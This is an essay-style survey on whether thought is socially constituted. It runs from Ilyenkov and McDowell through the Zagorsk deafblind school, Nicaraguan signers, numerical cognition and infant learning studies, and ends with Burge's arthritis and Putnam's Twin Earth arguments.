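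A claim between these two is that some thoughts are like castling. The rules of chess define castling, so nobody can castle without the game, however they learned the move. If thinking that a banknote is worth five pounds is similar, then money is part of what makes it that thought. This reply works well for thoughts about things that practices create. To extend it to the thought that there are seven cups on the table, a strong culturalist has to argue that numbers and cups enter a person's thinking only through practices such as counting and drinking. Ilyenkov believed this, but his examples do not prove it, because coins and plays are themselves things that practices create.

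The reply also supports the claim that thought depends on other people's practices more clearly than the claim that it depends on the thinker's own past. Suppose an exact copy of the girl came into being by chance in her father's kitchen. He hands the copy a spoon, and she eats her soup with it. The copy can think about spoons immediately if a thinker only has to be able to take part in a practice that exists around her, but not if a thinker must have acquired the practice from other people. The first three tenets are compatible with either answer. Only the fourth, which concerns how a child becomes a conscious being, refers to the child's history.

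Bakhurst now explains internalisation as the gradual mastery of a shared activity, rather than as outer events moving inwards. A child first joins somebody else in an activity, such as using a word, and has mastered it when she can use the word on purpose and knows that she is doing so. He adds that Alexei Leontiev, Vygotsky's former colleague, wavered between treating internalisation as an empirical theory and as a philosophical one. Bakhurst himself thinks the claim that human action is essentially social rests on reflection about what action is. Observing children can add detail about how they learn, but could not by itself establish that claim.

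### Teaching a creature that has no mind

If a child has no mind until she takes over social activities, it is hard to see how anybody could teach them to her. Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised this objection against followers of Wittgenstein, who had described a child's first language learning as a kind of training. They complained that Wittgenstein gave no intelligible account of how training could teach anything to a creature that did not already have a mind (cited in Bakhurst 2015, *Training, Transformation and Education*). This goes further than Fodor's earlier objection that a learner must already have the concept, since the worry here is that she must already be able to learn.

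The philosopher Meredith Williams answers that adults treat beginners as if they had already mastered the practice. A two-year-old looks at three cups and says "three", and her father says "Yes, three!" In Williams's view, the child's word counts as a judgement only because people who can already judge treat it as one. Parents do treat children this way. But people also treat parrots this way, and parrots don't learn to judge as a result. Williams still has to explain why the child can eventually judge without this help.

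The same difficulty is central to the debate about John McDowell's book *Mind and World* (1994). McDowell wrote that human beings are "born mere animals" and become thinkers and intentional agents as they grow up, mainly through learning language. He meant that they learn to respond to reasons. A dog may run from smoke, but an adult can take the smoke as a reason to believe that there is a fire, and can ask whether it is a good reason. McDowell called the realm of such rational relations "the space of reasons" and doubted that any creature could be born able to respond to them. He called this ability a second nature, because people acquire it through upbringing but it is still a natural part of an adult's life.

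McDowell thought it obvious, once a philosopher stops worrying, that adults acquire their conceptual capacities, and he did not think this needed much theory. His view is weaker than Ilyenkov's in one respect, because he held that other people bring the child into the space of reasons but not that a community creates the standards of good reasoning by agreeing on them.

Sebastian Rödl, a German philosopher, rejects the idea that language transforms a mere animal. According to Bakhurst, Rödl argues that training is the wrong model for what happens between parents and babies, and he takes this to refute McDowell's account. When a mother smiles at her baby and the baby smiles back, they are already doing something together, and she is not shaping an animal's behaviour. Rödl's reflections suggest that even a baby has some primitive sense of "we", in which case it was never a mere animal.

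Bakhurst agrees with Rödl about training but not about the conclusion. He draws on Vygotsky and Tomasello to add to McDowell's account the child's own part in creating the relationships that make language possible. Tomasello distinguishes joint intentionality, in which two people pursue something together in the moment, from collective intentionality, which depends on a group's norms and conventions. Children manage joint intentionality at about age one but aren't comfortable with collective intentionality until about three. A one-year-old who brings her father a cup, and frowns when he puts it aside, is negotiating with him. By the time he teaches her the norms of counting, she is already good at doing things with other people.

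This answers Fodor and Lepore, but only by admitting that the child has a mind of some kind before she learns a language. Bakhurst argues that McDowell can admit this without giving up his position. For McDowell, thought requires a network of concepts and self-consciousness. Tomasello credits apes and infants with something less demanding, the ability to imagine a situation, try out an action mentally and judge whether it would work. A creature could have this ability without being capable of thought in McDowell's sense.

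The claim that language transforms the mind then risks being true by definition, because if "thought" means thought with the kind of concepts that language supplies, children need language for it. To avoid this, McDowell needs the transformation to change more than the concepts a child has. Bakhurst suggests that it does, writing that reason may transform our animal nature but does not cancel it. An adult still gets hungry, for example, but she can ask herself whether to eat now or wait for her friends. The real disagreement between McDowell and his critics is perhaps whether this makes adult hunger a different kind of state from a baby's, or the same state accompanied by more thoughts.

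### Aristotle's brain and Democritus's

In 1968 the philosopher David Dubrovsky published an article in the Soviet journal *Voprosy filosofii* that attacked Ilyenkov and Mikhailov for dismissing the mind-body problem and denying that genes help to form a personality. Ilyenkov had written that Aristotle's brain did not differ in any important way from that of Democritus, although the two philosophers held opposite views. He inferred that something other than anatomy must explain the difference in their views.

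Dubrovsky replied that everybody's brain is different, especially in its fine structure. According to Ivanov, Ilyenkov answered that such differences are within a normal range and that healthy human brains are equally suited to all specifically human functions. A doctor who saw these differences through a microscope would see no reason to intervene. Dubrovsky had also argued that if people grow up in roughly the same society, the differences between them must come from their bodies. Ilyenkov suggested instead that people are roughly the same, while the society around each of them is different. Ivanov considers the arguments on the two sides about equally strong.

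Dubrovsky was right that the brains of two men who disagree about whether everything is made of atoms must differ somewhere, if only because each man can state and defend his own view. The example therefore shows at most that gross anatomy is a poor guide to what somebody believes, not that people with the same brain could have different thoughts.

Dubrovsky was also right that genes matter. Ilyenkov maintained that social activity determines the specifically human functions of the brain 100 per cent, "not 90 and not even 99", which is not credible as a claim about causes. Dubrovsky (2023), in *To the 50th Anniversary of Debates with E.V. Ilyenkov*, recalls that scientists already had reports of striking similarities between identical twins who had grown up apart. He insists that he never called genes decisive, only important, and that he always regarded a social environment as necessary.

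But these facts do little to weaken the claim that practices help to constitute thoughts. A talent for chess may be largely genetic, but the rules alone determine what counts as castling. Twins raised in different countries might both be stubborn and quick at arithmetic, while one thinks about rent in pesos and the other about a tithe of rice. Genes may explain why both learned quickly without explaining what makes one twin's thought a thought about pesos. Ilyenkov could therefore have given up the 100 per cent figure and kept his theory of the ideal.

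### What antireductionism denies

Antireductionism here is the view that facts about an individual's brain cannot fully explain mental life, because social practices help to constitute it. Ilyenkov thought the brain was important, though opponents of antireductionism sometimes take the view to mean that it isn't. He wrote that an individual, not a brain, does the thinking, but with the help of a brain. He also held that mental functions and the corresponding zones of the brain develop together after birth. He opposed "brainism", which Lotz, in *Review of The Heart of the Matter*, explains as the reduction of mind to the physiology of the brain.

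Dubrovsky has a good example against a careless version of the view. When Bakhurst sees a woman he knows, his image of her lasts only as long as a certain system in his brain is active. Dubrovsky asks why the image should not then belong to the brain as much as to the person. An antireductionist can accept everything he says about the brain system, including that there would be no image without it. The example concerns only the carrier of the image, which Ivanov also distinguishes from its content. The antireductionist claims that even a complete description of the carrier would leave out part of what gives the image its content.

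The example also shows that dependence on something outside the brain need not be social. If the woman has an identical twin, a brain scan might not reveal which sister Bakhurst is seeing, because that depends on who is standing in front of him. This dependence involves no custom or convention. Antireductionists like Ilyenkov therefore need cases in which the content of a thought depends on shared practices, such as thoughts about money, castling or perhaps the number of cups.

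Antireductionists also have to do more than deny that the brain's material matters. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, not what they are made of, agree that very different materials could carry the same thought. Ivanov notices that Ilyenkov's reply to Dubrovsky about brains within the normal range sounds like functionalism. But a functionalist can still believe that the organisation of a person's brain, taken alone, determines everything that person thinks. Ilyenkov could not, since he placed a person's psychological characteristics in relations between people and the things they make for one another. An antireductionist can accept that every difference between the girl's thoughts comes with some difference in her brain, and need only deny that the brain states alone explain why one thought is about spoons and another is about money.

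## What people with missing or different social experience can think and do

In 1963 a boarding school for deafblind children opened in Zagorsk, a town near Moscow, largely through the efforts of the psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov. Deafblind children depend much more on deliberate teaching than children who can see and hear, who pick up a great deal from other people without anybody noticing. Meshcheryakov therefore thought the school's teachers could watch a mind form in slow, separate steps. His friend Ilyenkov came to see the school as the best evidence that the human mind is thoroughly social.

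### From a spoonful of food to finger-spelling

Meshcheryakov began with food, since even the most passive child got hungry. A teacher fed a girl called Nina, who was at least four, by pouring the first spoonful into her mouth. The teacher left the second on the spoon until Nina gripped the food with her upper lip. Over weeks or months the teacher waited for Nina to do slightly more each time, and later taught her to react to the smell or warmth of the food before the spoon touched her. Bakhurst and Padden compare this stage to the way behaviourists train animals with rewards.

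Next, teacher and child did everyday jobs together, such as washing and dressing. At first the adult moved the child's arms and legs through the whole routine, and gradually the child joined in. Meshcheryakov (1974), in *Awakening to Life*, described the change as a sum. If the whole action counts as one, the adult's share *a* and the child's share *c* should always satisfy

*a* + *c* = 1

with *a* falling from one to nought as *c* rises from nought to one. The adult has to give up exactly as much as the child can take over. If the adult lets go too early, the trousers stay around the child's knees. If the adult lets go too late, the child just waits for somebody else to do the dressing.

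Children usually got stuck on the difficult parts, so the adult and child had to divide the work and let each other know what came next. In Meshcheryakov's view, this gave the child a reason and a means to communicate. The nudge the adult used to start the child off became a signal. Moving the hands up from ankle to waist came to mean putting on trousers, and raising a cupped hand to the mouth came to mean drinking. The child then had to learn that people can refer to an action without doing it.

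Children learned gestures before words. The teacher spelled each word into the child's palm with a hand shape for each letter, and the child at first took the whole word for another gesture. The child learned the alphabet, and then Braille, only after learning several dozen words. Meshcheryakov describes a girl called Elena who knew more than thirty signs after two months at the home and ninety by the end of her first year. Before she could spell, she moved her fingers on other children's palms, apparently copying the older pupils' conversations. Pupils learned the numbers up to a thousand in their first year of formal lessons, using counting sticks and an abacus, and started addition a year later.

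A deafblind child could also find things out without being told. Ilyenkov's 1973 report *On the Work of Meshcheryakov* describes a girl called Julia who walked along a ravine and afterwards modelled its outline in plasticine. Other people had presumably taught her to use plasticine, but she learned the shape of the ravine from her own movements.

### Four graduates and a disputed past

Four of Meshcheryakov's pupils, Yuri Lerner, Natalia Korneeva, Sergei Sirotkin and Alexander Suvorov, graduated in psychology from Moscow University in 1977. Suvorov became a professor and wrote more than 270 publications.

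Ilyenkov thought their success proved his theory. In a 1975 talk published in English as *A Contribution to a Conversation About Meshcheriakov* (2007), he had claimed that a child born deaf and blind has no mind, not even an animal's. He said such a child would starve without a sound even with food ten centimetres away. He repeated the claim in 1977 in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's journal, and named the four graduates as people whom Soviet education had rescued from this condition. He argued that if teachers could start from nothing and produce university graduates, everything specifically human in the mind must come from society.

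But the four did not start from nothing. Sorokin, Darinskaia and colleagues (2024), in *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist*, give these histories:

| Pupil | Sight | Hearing | Age on entering the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner | Lost at 4 | Lost at 7 | 17 |
| Korneeva | Impaired from 2½ | Began to fail by 11 | 13 |
| Sirotkin | Lost at 5 | Impaired from birth | 14 |
| Suvorov | Much worse by 4 | Worse by 9 | About 11 |

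Bakhurst and Padden, citing Meshcheryakov's case notes, write that three of the four were not deafblind from birth or infancy, which implies that the fourth was. Sorokin and colleagues report that none was deafblind from birth and that all four had been able to speak and had visual memories. No history in the table clearly matches Bakhurst and Padden's exception. Sirotkin's is the closest, but he could see until he was five.

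Dubrovsky, Ilyenkov's old opponent, accuses him of deliberate falsification. He says that two of the four students still had some hearing and the other two some sight, and that Suvorov travelled around Moscow alone on public transport. Sirotkin later sided with Dubrovsky, saying that Ilyenkov had knowingly hidden facts to keep the theory pure. He also described a bitter conflict over a story published in 1977 that showed the four listening to symphonies and looking at cars. Sirotkin and his co-author say Ilyenkov demanded that the students break off contact with the story's writer.

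The philosopher Yuri Pushchaev thinks Ilyenkov was mistaken, not dishonest. Meshcheryakov had published the pupils' histories in his book, which also says that deafblindness usually results from illness. Meshcheryakov believed that children who lose their sight and hearing early return to the condition of those who never had them, so the difference may not have seemed important to Ilyenkov. Dubrovsky replies that the four pupils lost their sight and hearing much too late for this excuse to apply. Bakhurst and Padden add that no Soviet publication of the 1970s would have printed an article on the subject unless it celebrated Soviet science, and that Ilyenkov was trying to get funding for the work. These circumstances make his behaviour easier to understand, but the *Kommunist* article still misled its readers.

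Russian philosophers are still arguing about the case. In *Returning to the Philosophers' Polemic About Deafblindness* (2024), Vadim Rozin sides with Dubrovsky and compares Zagorsk with the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's attempt to domesticate foxes by breeding. Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms, where people already fed and handled them, so Rozin thinks the starting point of both projects was misdescribed.

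Ilyenkov's conclusion would not follow even if all four pupils had been deafblind from birth. As Bakhurst and Padden point out, the lessons might only have stimulated inborn abilities. The pupils could have needed lessons to develop these abilities, as a seed needs water to grow, without the lessons determining the content of what developed.

Dubrovsky and his allies seem to accept the same faulty inference. They agree that success with children deafblind from birth would have proved Ilyenkov right, and object only that these children were not deafblind from birth. But Lerner heard his family talk for seven years, and that was social experience too. His early history makes his case unsuitable as a test of Ilyenkov's theory, but it doesn't refute the theory.

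The description of the untaught child is also doubtful, partly because much of it comes from anecdotes and parents' memories. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed children who were born deaf and blind, and they smiled, laughed and cried, although Meshcheryakov believed that deafblind children have to learn even to smile.

Meshcheryakov also asked why teaching a monkey to use a spoon does not make it human. He answered that animals inherit their behaviour mainly through their genes, and people mainly through culture. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on an inborn difference between monkeys and children, which is hard to reconcile with Ilyenkov's claim that biology contributes nothing specifically human.

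### A toy that moves while somebody is out

Studies of deaf people in Nicaragua provide a better test, because they compare people whose experience of language differed in known ways. Before the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up in hearing families who did not sign. Then a new centre for special education in Managua brought deaf children together, and they began to create Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger children learned it from them and made it richer, so adults who had learned the early form lived in the same city as younger people who had learned a fuller one.

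In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas used a task that needed little language to test whether these signers understood that people can hold false beliefs. Scientific American describes a picture story in which two boys put a toy under a bed, and one of them moves it while the other is out of the room. The signer then chooses the picture that completes the story. Someone who understands false belief should choose the one in which the returning boy looks under the bed.

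Adults who had learned the early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language as children used few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", and they failed a false-belief task. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years and found that those whose language developed also improved at understanding false beliefs. According to The Transmitter, the older signers had picked up mental-state vocabulary by mixing with younger ones.

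These adults already had decades of social life, so Pyers and Senghas concluded that language contributes something beyond social experience in general. The improvement over two years is good evidence for this. But people who learn to sign "think" also start having conversations about what others think, so we cannot easily tell from the study whether the new words or the new conversations caused the improvement.

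In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (2006), Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39. Those who had been exposed to sign language by the age of ten were more likely to succeed on a false-belief task.

Some deaf Nicaraguans never join the signing community. They communicate with their families through homesign, gestures they have made up themselves and their relatives only partly share. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four adult homesigners with a mean age of 31.5, and compared them with six of the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language and up to eight hearing Spanish speakers who had almost no schooling.

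The homesigners could tell what the experimenter saw on the far side of a card, and did as well as the other groups at judging how an object looked from someone else's position. They also passed a false-photograph task, which requires remembering what a picture shows after the scene has changed. But they did worse than both other groups on false-belief tasks, even when the tasks needed very little language.

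An old photograph and an out-of-date belief both fail to match the present world. Since the homesigners could cope with the photograph, their difficulty seems to be with beliefs in particular. Schooling is unlikely to explain it, because the Spanish speakers had averaged less than half a year at school, about the same as the homesigners. However, there were only four homesigners, and some members of the comparison groups also failed the false-belief tasks.

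Language might supply the concept of a false belief, or it might help people use a concept they already have. The philosopher Evan Westra, who thinks the concept is innate, defends the second possibility. He argues that children who fail false-belief tasks have yet to learn how people talk about beliefs, and so misunderstand what the experimenter wants to know. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon gave this kind of view some support in 2005, when they found that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone with a false belief about an object's location searched somewhere that did not fit that belief. Other researchers have since had trouble repeating several related results with babies and toddlers.

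Deaf children of hearing parents provide some evidence against Westra. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews studies in which such children were late to understand false beliefs if their language was delayed, even on tasks that used hardly any words. Their success was predicted by their vocabulary and by their understanding of sentences with one claim inside another, such as "he thinks that the toy is under the bed". If they had only misunderstood the experimenter's question, they should have done better on the tasks with few words.

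The link with language does not appear in every study. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025), a review, describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones at understanding sarcasm, double bluff and beliefs about beliefs. The age at which the deaf participants had learned to sign made no difference. But the researchers included people who had failed the control questions, and the written test may have put weaker readers at a disadvantage.

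Pyers has also tested how well Nicaraguan signers find hidden objects in a room. She told National Geographic that the skills involved depend on having acquired a language, though it can be any language. If she is right, language helps with some thinking about space as well as with thinking about minds. Julia's model of the ravine suggests that some spatial thinking does not require language.

### Seven without a word for seven

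Homesigners seem to find it difficult to think about exact numbers such as seven. In *Number Without a Language Model* (2011), Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who lived among people who count, had jobs and handled money. When they used their fingers to communicate a number above three, they often held up slightly too many or too few. They also made mistakes when laying out as many objects as they saw in front of them. Their answers were usually close, which suggests that they were estimating.

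This result helps to interpret earlier studies in the Amazon. The Pirahã of Brazil have no words for exact numbers. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Peter Gordon found that they became inaccurate at matching sets of more than about three objects. But the Pirahã have little use for exact numbers in daily life, so they may have had no reason to care whether there were six nuts or seven. The homesigners also estimated, even though they had plenty of reasons to care about exact numbers.

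Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues gave a different account of the Pirahã in *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008). The 14 people they tested could accurately match up to ten objects when they could see the objects and line up their own alongside. They made errors when the objects were hidden, or when they had to lay out their own in a different direction. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand that two sets can match exactly, and that number words are a tool for remembering and comparing quantities.

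Caleb Everett and Keren Madora then repeated the simplest matching task in another village and found that people made errors with quantities above three, even with all the objects in view. In *Quantity Recognition Among Speakers of an Anumeric Language* (2012), they suggested that the results differed because Madora had earlier taught some invented number words in the village where Frank and colleagues worked. If so, the apparent counterexample may be evidence that even a little teaching can greatly improve performance on the task.

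The Mundurukú of Brazil have number words only up to about five and use the higher ones loosely. For *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2004), Pierre Pica, Cathy Lemer and colleagues tested 55 Mundurukú and ten French speakers. The Mundurukú could tell which of two groups had more dots, and could roughly add two groups, even with numbers far beyond any they could name. They had trouble with exact subtraction when the starting number was above four or five.

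These studies compare groups that differ in many ways besides number words. Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi avoided this problem in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (2022) by testing 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, some of whom could count much further than others. They estimated how many objects each person could match exactly before beginning to approximate. Nobody matched exactly beyond the highest number they could count to. This is the strongest evidence that people who think exactly about seven use a counting sequence to do so.

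People normally learn a counting sequence from others, but the first people to count cannot have learned that way. They may have used fingers, notches or pebbles before they had words. So the need for other people is probably practical rather than absolute. Most people would never invent counting alone, though these studies don't rule out that a patient person could do it in isolation.

### Live speakers and recorded ones

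Babies can lose the ability to hear differences between speech sounds that the language around them does not use. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu tested whether a little contact with a foreign language prevents this, and whether the contact has to be with a person. Mandarin speakers read to and played with American nine-month-olds in twelve sessions, about five hours in all. Other babies had the same kind of sessions in English.

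Afterwards, the babies who had met Mandarin speakers could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that the English group confused. They did about as well as babies of a similar age in Taiwan. Kuhl and colleagues then played other American babies recordings of the same speakers and materials, either with video or with sound alone. These babies did no better than those who had heard only English.

The babies in the live sessions may have learned because the speakers responded to them, or because they paid more attention to a person than to a screen. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff partly separated these possibilities in *Skype Me!* (2014), a study of 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. The children learned new verbs from an adult on a video call as well as from an adult in the room, so a screen does not prevent learning if the person on it responds. They did not learn the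 verbs from a recording of an adult talking to another child.

Babies may learn better even from a recording if they have company. Sarah Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl let nine-month-olds start Mandarin videos by touching a screen, either alone or with another baby. In *Two Are Better Than One* (2018), they reported clearer signs of learning in the brain recordings of the babies who had watched in pairs. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so its presence presumably helped by making the session more exciting.

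Babies can also learn something about speech sounds from recordings alone. Jessica Maye, Janet Werker and LouAnn Gerken found in 2002 that a few minutes of recorded syllables changed which sounds babies of six and eight months could tell apart. Live company seems to help a lot in learning the sounds of a language, but it doesn't seem to be required. Telling two consonants apart is a skill that a baby can have without any thought about what the words mean.

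### White bears in the far north

In 1931 and 1932 Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria interviewed people in remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the Soviet government was setting up schools and collective farms. He wanted to know whether their new way of life was changing how they thought. He did not publish his full account until the 1970s, and it appeared in English as *Cognitive Development* (1976).

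Luria showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which one did not belong. People who had been to school usually picked the log, because the others are tools. Many peasants who could not read refused to remove anything, since a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. Of 26 such peasants, 21 grouped things only by how people use them together. All 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped them by category.

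Luria also gave people short logical problems. In one, he told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears there were, some peasants replied that they had never been there and could not say. One man answered that he had seen a black bear and did not want to talk about any others.

Luria concluded that new social conditions produce new forms of reasoning, but the people he compared differed in literacy, schooling, work and age all at once. Villagers may also have suspected the motives of an official from Moscow who asked them questions with obvious answers. A man who refuses to guess the colour of bears he has never seen is reasoning sensibly about what he knows, even if he is not answering the question.

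Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole were able to study literacy apart from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who invented their own script in the nineteenth century. The Vai teach the script to one another at home and use it mostly to write letters and keep records. Some also learn to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, and others learn English at government schools. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole compared several hundred adults with different combinations of these experiences.

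People who could read only the Vai script did not generally do better than non-readers at sorting objects or solving logical problems. English schooling did help, especially with explaining answers. The benefits of the other scripts were narrower and matched what people used them for. Vai letter-writers were better at explaining a board game to someone who did not know it, much as they had to explain things to distant readers in their letters. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at remembering a list that grew by one word at a time, which was similar to how they had memorised verses.

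Luria was probably wrong if he thought that literacy by itself teaches people to reason abstractly. School may mainly teach people to accept a stranger's premises and answer from those alone. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005) tested something close to this with Brazilian adults who had little or no schooling, and reported that they reasoned from the premises more often when the problem was about a distant planet. A story about another planet cannot teach logic in a few seconds, so these adults must already have been able to draw such conclusions.

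### Core knowledge and cognitive gadgets

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on the homesigner number study, argues in *What Babies Know* (2022) that babies have several innate systems of core knowledge, which deal with objects, places, number, shapes, other agents and social partners. Each system is limited. The one for number represents quantities only roughly, as people without number words seem to do.

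Spelke's best evidence comes from newborns, who have had almost no time to learn. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers* (2009), Véronique Izard, Coralie Sann, Spelke and Arlette Streri tested babies about two days old. The babies heard sequences of either four or twelve syllables and looked longer at pictures that showed the same number of objects. They had heard voices before, including in the womb, but nobody had taught them to match sounds with pictures. Newly hatched chicks raised alone also show some grasp of how objects behave when they go out of sight, so a brain can develop this kind of knowledge without any company.

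In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that some of the mechanisms people learn with are themselves cultural inventions, which children acquire from the adults around them. Her model is reading. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading, yet practised readers have a specialised brain system for it. Heyes thinks imitation, language and the ability to understand other people's minds develop in a similar way. In her view, babies inherit only a small starter kit, which includes a friendly temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn and to control their own behaviour.

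Imitation is the clearest test. To copy someone sticking out their tongue, a baby must connect the sight of another person's tongue with the feeling of its own, which it cannot see. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that very young babies can do this, and many psychologists took the ability to be innate. Heyes thinks babies learn the connection, largely because adults imitate them. If a father sticks out his tongue whenever his daughter does, she sees the movement while feeling herself make it.

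Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 babies from one to nine weeks of age and tested them with eleven gestures and sounds. The babies were no more likely to produce an action after seeing it than after seeing something else. Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the babies did imitate sticking out the tongue, and that the testing conditions had made imitation hard to detect. The dispute continues, but a strong, general ability to imitate at birth now looks unlikely.

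Meshcheryakov had come to a similar view at Zagorsk. He reported that deafblind children had to learn to imitate by holding an adult's hands during an action and then trying it themselves. He said people have no instinct to imitate, only the potential to do so. This fits Heyes's theory, but children who cannot see or hear other people have so little to copy that even a strong instinct might not show.

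Spelke and Heyes disagree less about number than about whether babies start with an understanding of other people as agents who have goals and see things. On number, Spelke accepts that children build the concept of seven with the help of language, and Heyes can accept that newborns have a rough sense of quantity. The evidence from the homesigners does not settle the disagreement about understanding people, because their grasp of what others see may have been inborn or learned during thirty years among family and friends.

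### Which thoughts need other people

People can think about objects, rough quantities and what somebody else sees without a shared language. They probably don't need other people to think about objects and rough quantities, beyond the care they need to survive. The case that they can think about what others see without other people's help is weaker, because every homesigner in these studies grew up in a family.

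Thoughts of exact numbers above about four are the best example of content that people do not normally acquire without help. The evidence supports the necessity claim well here, if the claim means only that people who never learn a counting system from others do not in fact develop these thoughts. People do not seem to need schooling to draw a conclusion from premises, though schooling makes them more willing to do it when a stranger asks.

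Language clearly helps people pass false-belief tests, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them the concept of false belief. It is also unclear whether babies must be imitated in order to learn to imitate. If Heyes is right that they must, social experience supplies one of the main tools children later use to learn from other people.

An internalist can accept all of these findings, because the people in them differ internally as well as in their social histories. When a homesigner lays out eight tokens to match seven, the homesigner's brain presumably lacks something that the girl's brain uses to keep an exact count.

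## Whether identical brains with different histories think the same thoughts

No two real people have identical brains, so philosophers have imagined people who do. Some of these imagined people live in communities that use a word differently, and one has no past.

### A pain in the thigh

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that he has it in his wrists and fingers, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. When his thigh starts to hurt, he tells his doctor he is afraid his arthritis has spread there. The doctor says this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

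Burge then imagined the same life with one change. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, everything inside the man is the same, including his illnesses, his pains and what he silently says to himself. He also hears and says the same words at the same times. But the doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed laypeople around him use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints, including the one in his thigh. Philosophers often call this wider group "tharthritis".

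In Burge's view, the man in this other community has no thoughts about arthritis. Nobody has taught him a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how else he could have acquired the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is thinking about tharthritis, and he is right. In our community he says the same words, but he is thinking about arthritis, and he is wrong. If Burge is right, intrinsic duplicates can think different things because their neighbours use a word differently. This view is called social externalism.

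The argument has four premises:

1. In our community, the man really believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, even though he misunderstands the word.
2. He could have been the same inside, and have heard and said the same words, in a community that used "arthritis" more widely.
3. In that community he would have had no beliefs about arthritis.
4. A belief about arthritis and a belief about tharthritis have different contents.

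We can easily grant that the man could have been the same in the other community. He picked up "arthritis" from casual talk or reading, and by chance nobody used it in a way that would have corrected him. A belief about arthritis also plausibly differs in content from a belief about tharthritis, since one can be true when the other is false.

Pitt points out in *Loar's Compromised Internalism* that the argument depends mainly on whether the man in our community really believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. If he doesn't, the comparison with the other community shows nothing. Burge's main reason for thinking he does is that people would naturally describe his mistake this way, and we should take natural descriptions literally unless we have a reason not to. The man also shows deference, which means using a word with the meaning that others, such as experts, give it. He accepts that he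 was wrong instead of telling the doctor that he has his own meaning for "arthritis".

Some critics doubt that we can learn much about people's thoughts from which descriptions of them sound natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks that judgements about what sounds natural are evidence, at most, of how people ordinarily talk about minds, and that researchers studying how minds work can ignore them. The judgements may also differ between cultures. In one survey, most of the East Asian participants rejected a judgement about proper names that many philosophers had relied on. These doubts are a reason to look for arguments that don't rest on what sounds natural, though they don't refute Burge.

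### The same sounds from different speakers

Suppose the patient first heard the word when his aunt said, "My arthritis is bad today." In both communities he hears these sounds and nods. McKinsey therefore describes his entire personal history as exactly the same in the two situations, even though his aunt was telling him about her arthritis in our community and about her tharthritis in the other.

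Whether the man in Burge's example has the same social interaction history in both communities depends on how we describe that history. If we list only the sounds he heard and the responses he made, the histories are identical and cannot explain any difference in what he thinks. They differ only if we also include what the other speakers meant. Readers of Burge often miss this because they naturally assume that a case about the social nature of thought must involve different upbringings.

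Full determination is the claim that the same social history always yields the same content. If Burge is right, this claim is false when histories are described as sounds and responses, because the same sounds and responses go with thoughts about arthritis in one community and about tharthritis in the other. His argument does not refute the claim when histories are described by what people meant.

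But a history described in terms of meanings presupposes other people's thoughts. It can explain why the man thinks about arthritis by the fact that his aunt and her doctor already did, but not how anybody first came to think about it. Somebody must have acquired the thought in another way, perhaps by examining patients with swollen joints.

### Water on another planet and the name of a physicist

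Burge developed an idea that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that an Earth speaker of that time who said "water" was referring to H2O, and that an identical speaker on Twin Earth was referring to XYZ.

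Putnam's conclusion was about words, but in *Other Bodies* (1982) Burge argued that the speakers' thoughts differ too. He first described a case in which the content of a thought stays the same. Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If somebody had replaced it with a rotten but identical-looking apple, his belief would have been false, but Burge thinks it would have had the same content, applied to a different apple. The word "this" likewise picks out different things on different occasions, whereas "water" in English refers to the same liquid whoever says it and wherever they are. A person who hopes to find water and a twin who hopes to find XYZ therefore have hopes with different contents.

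People are largely made of water, so a person on Twin Earth could not be an exact physical copy of one on Earth. The example works better with aluminium, because people's bodies normally contain little of it. Burge notes that somebody can think about aluminium without a clear idea of what it looks or feels like. In that case, other people connect the thinker with the metal. Putnam had similarly argued that he could talk about elms, even though he could not tell them from beeches, because experts could.

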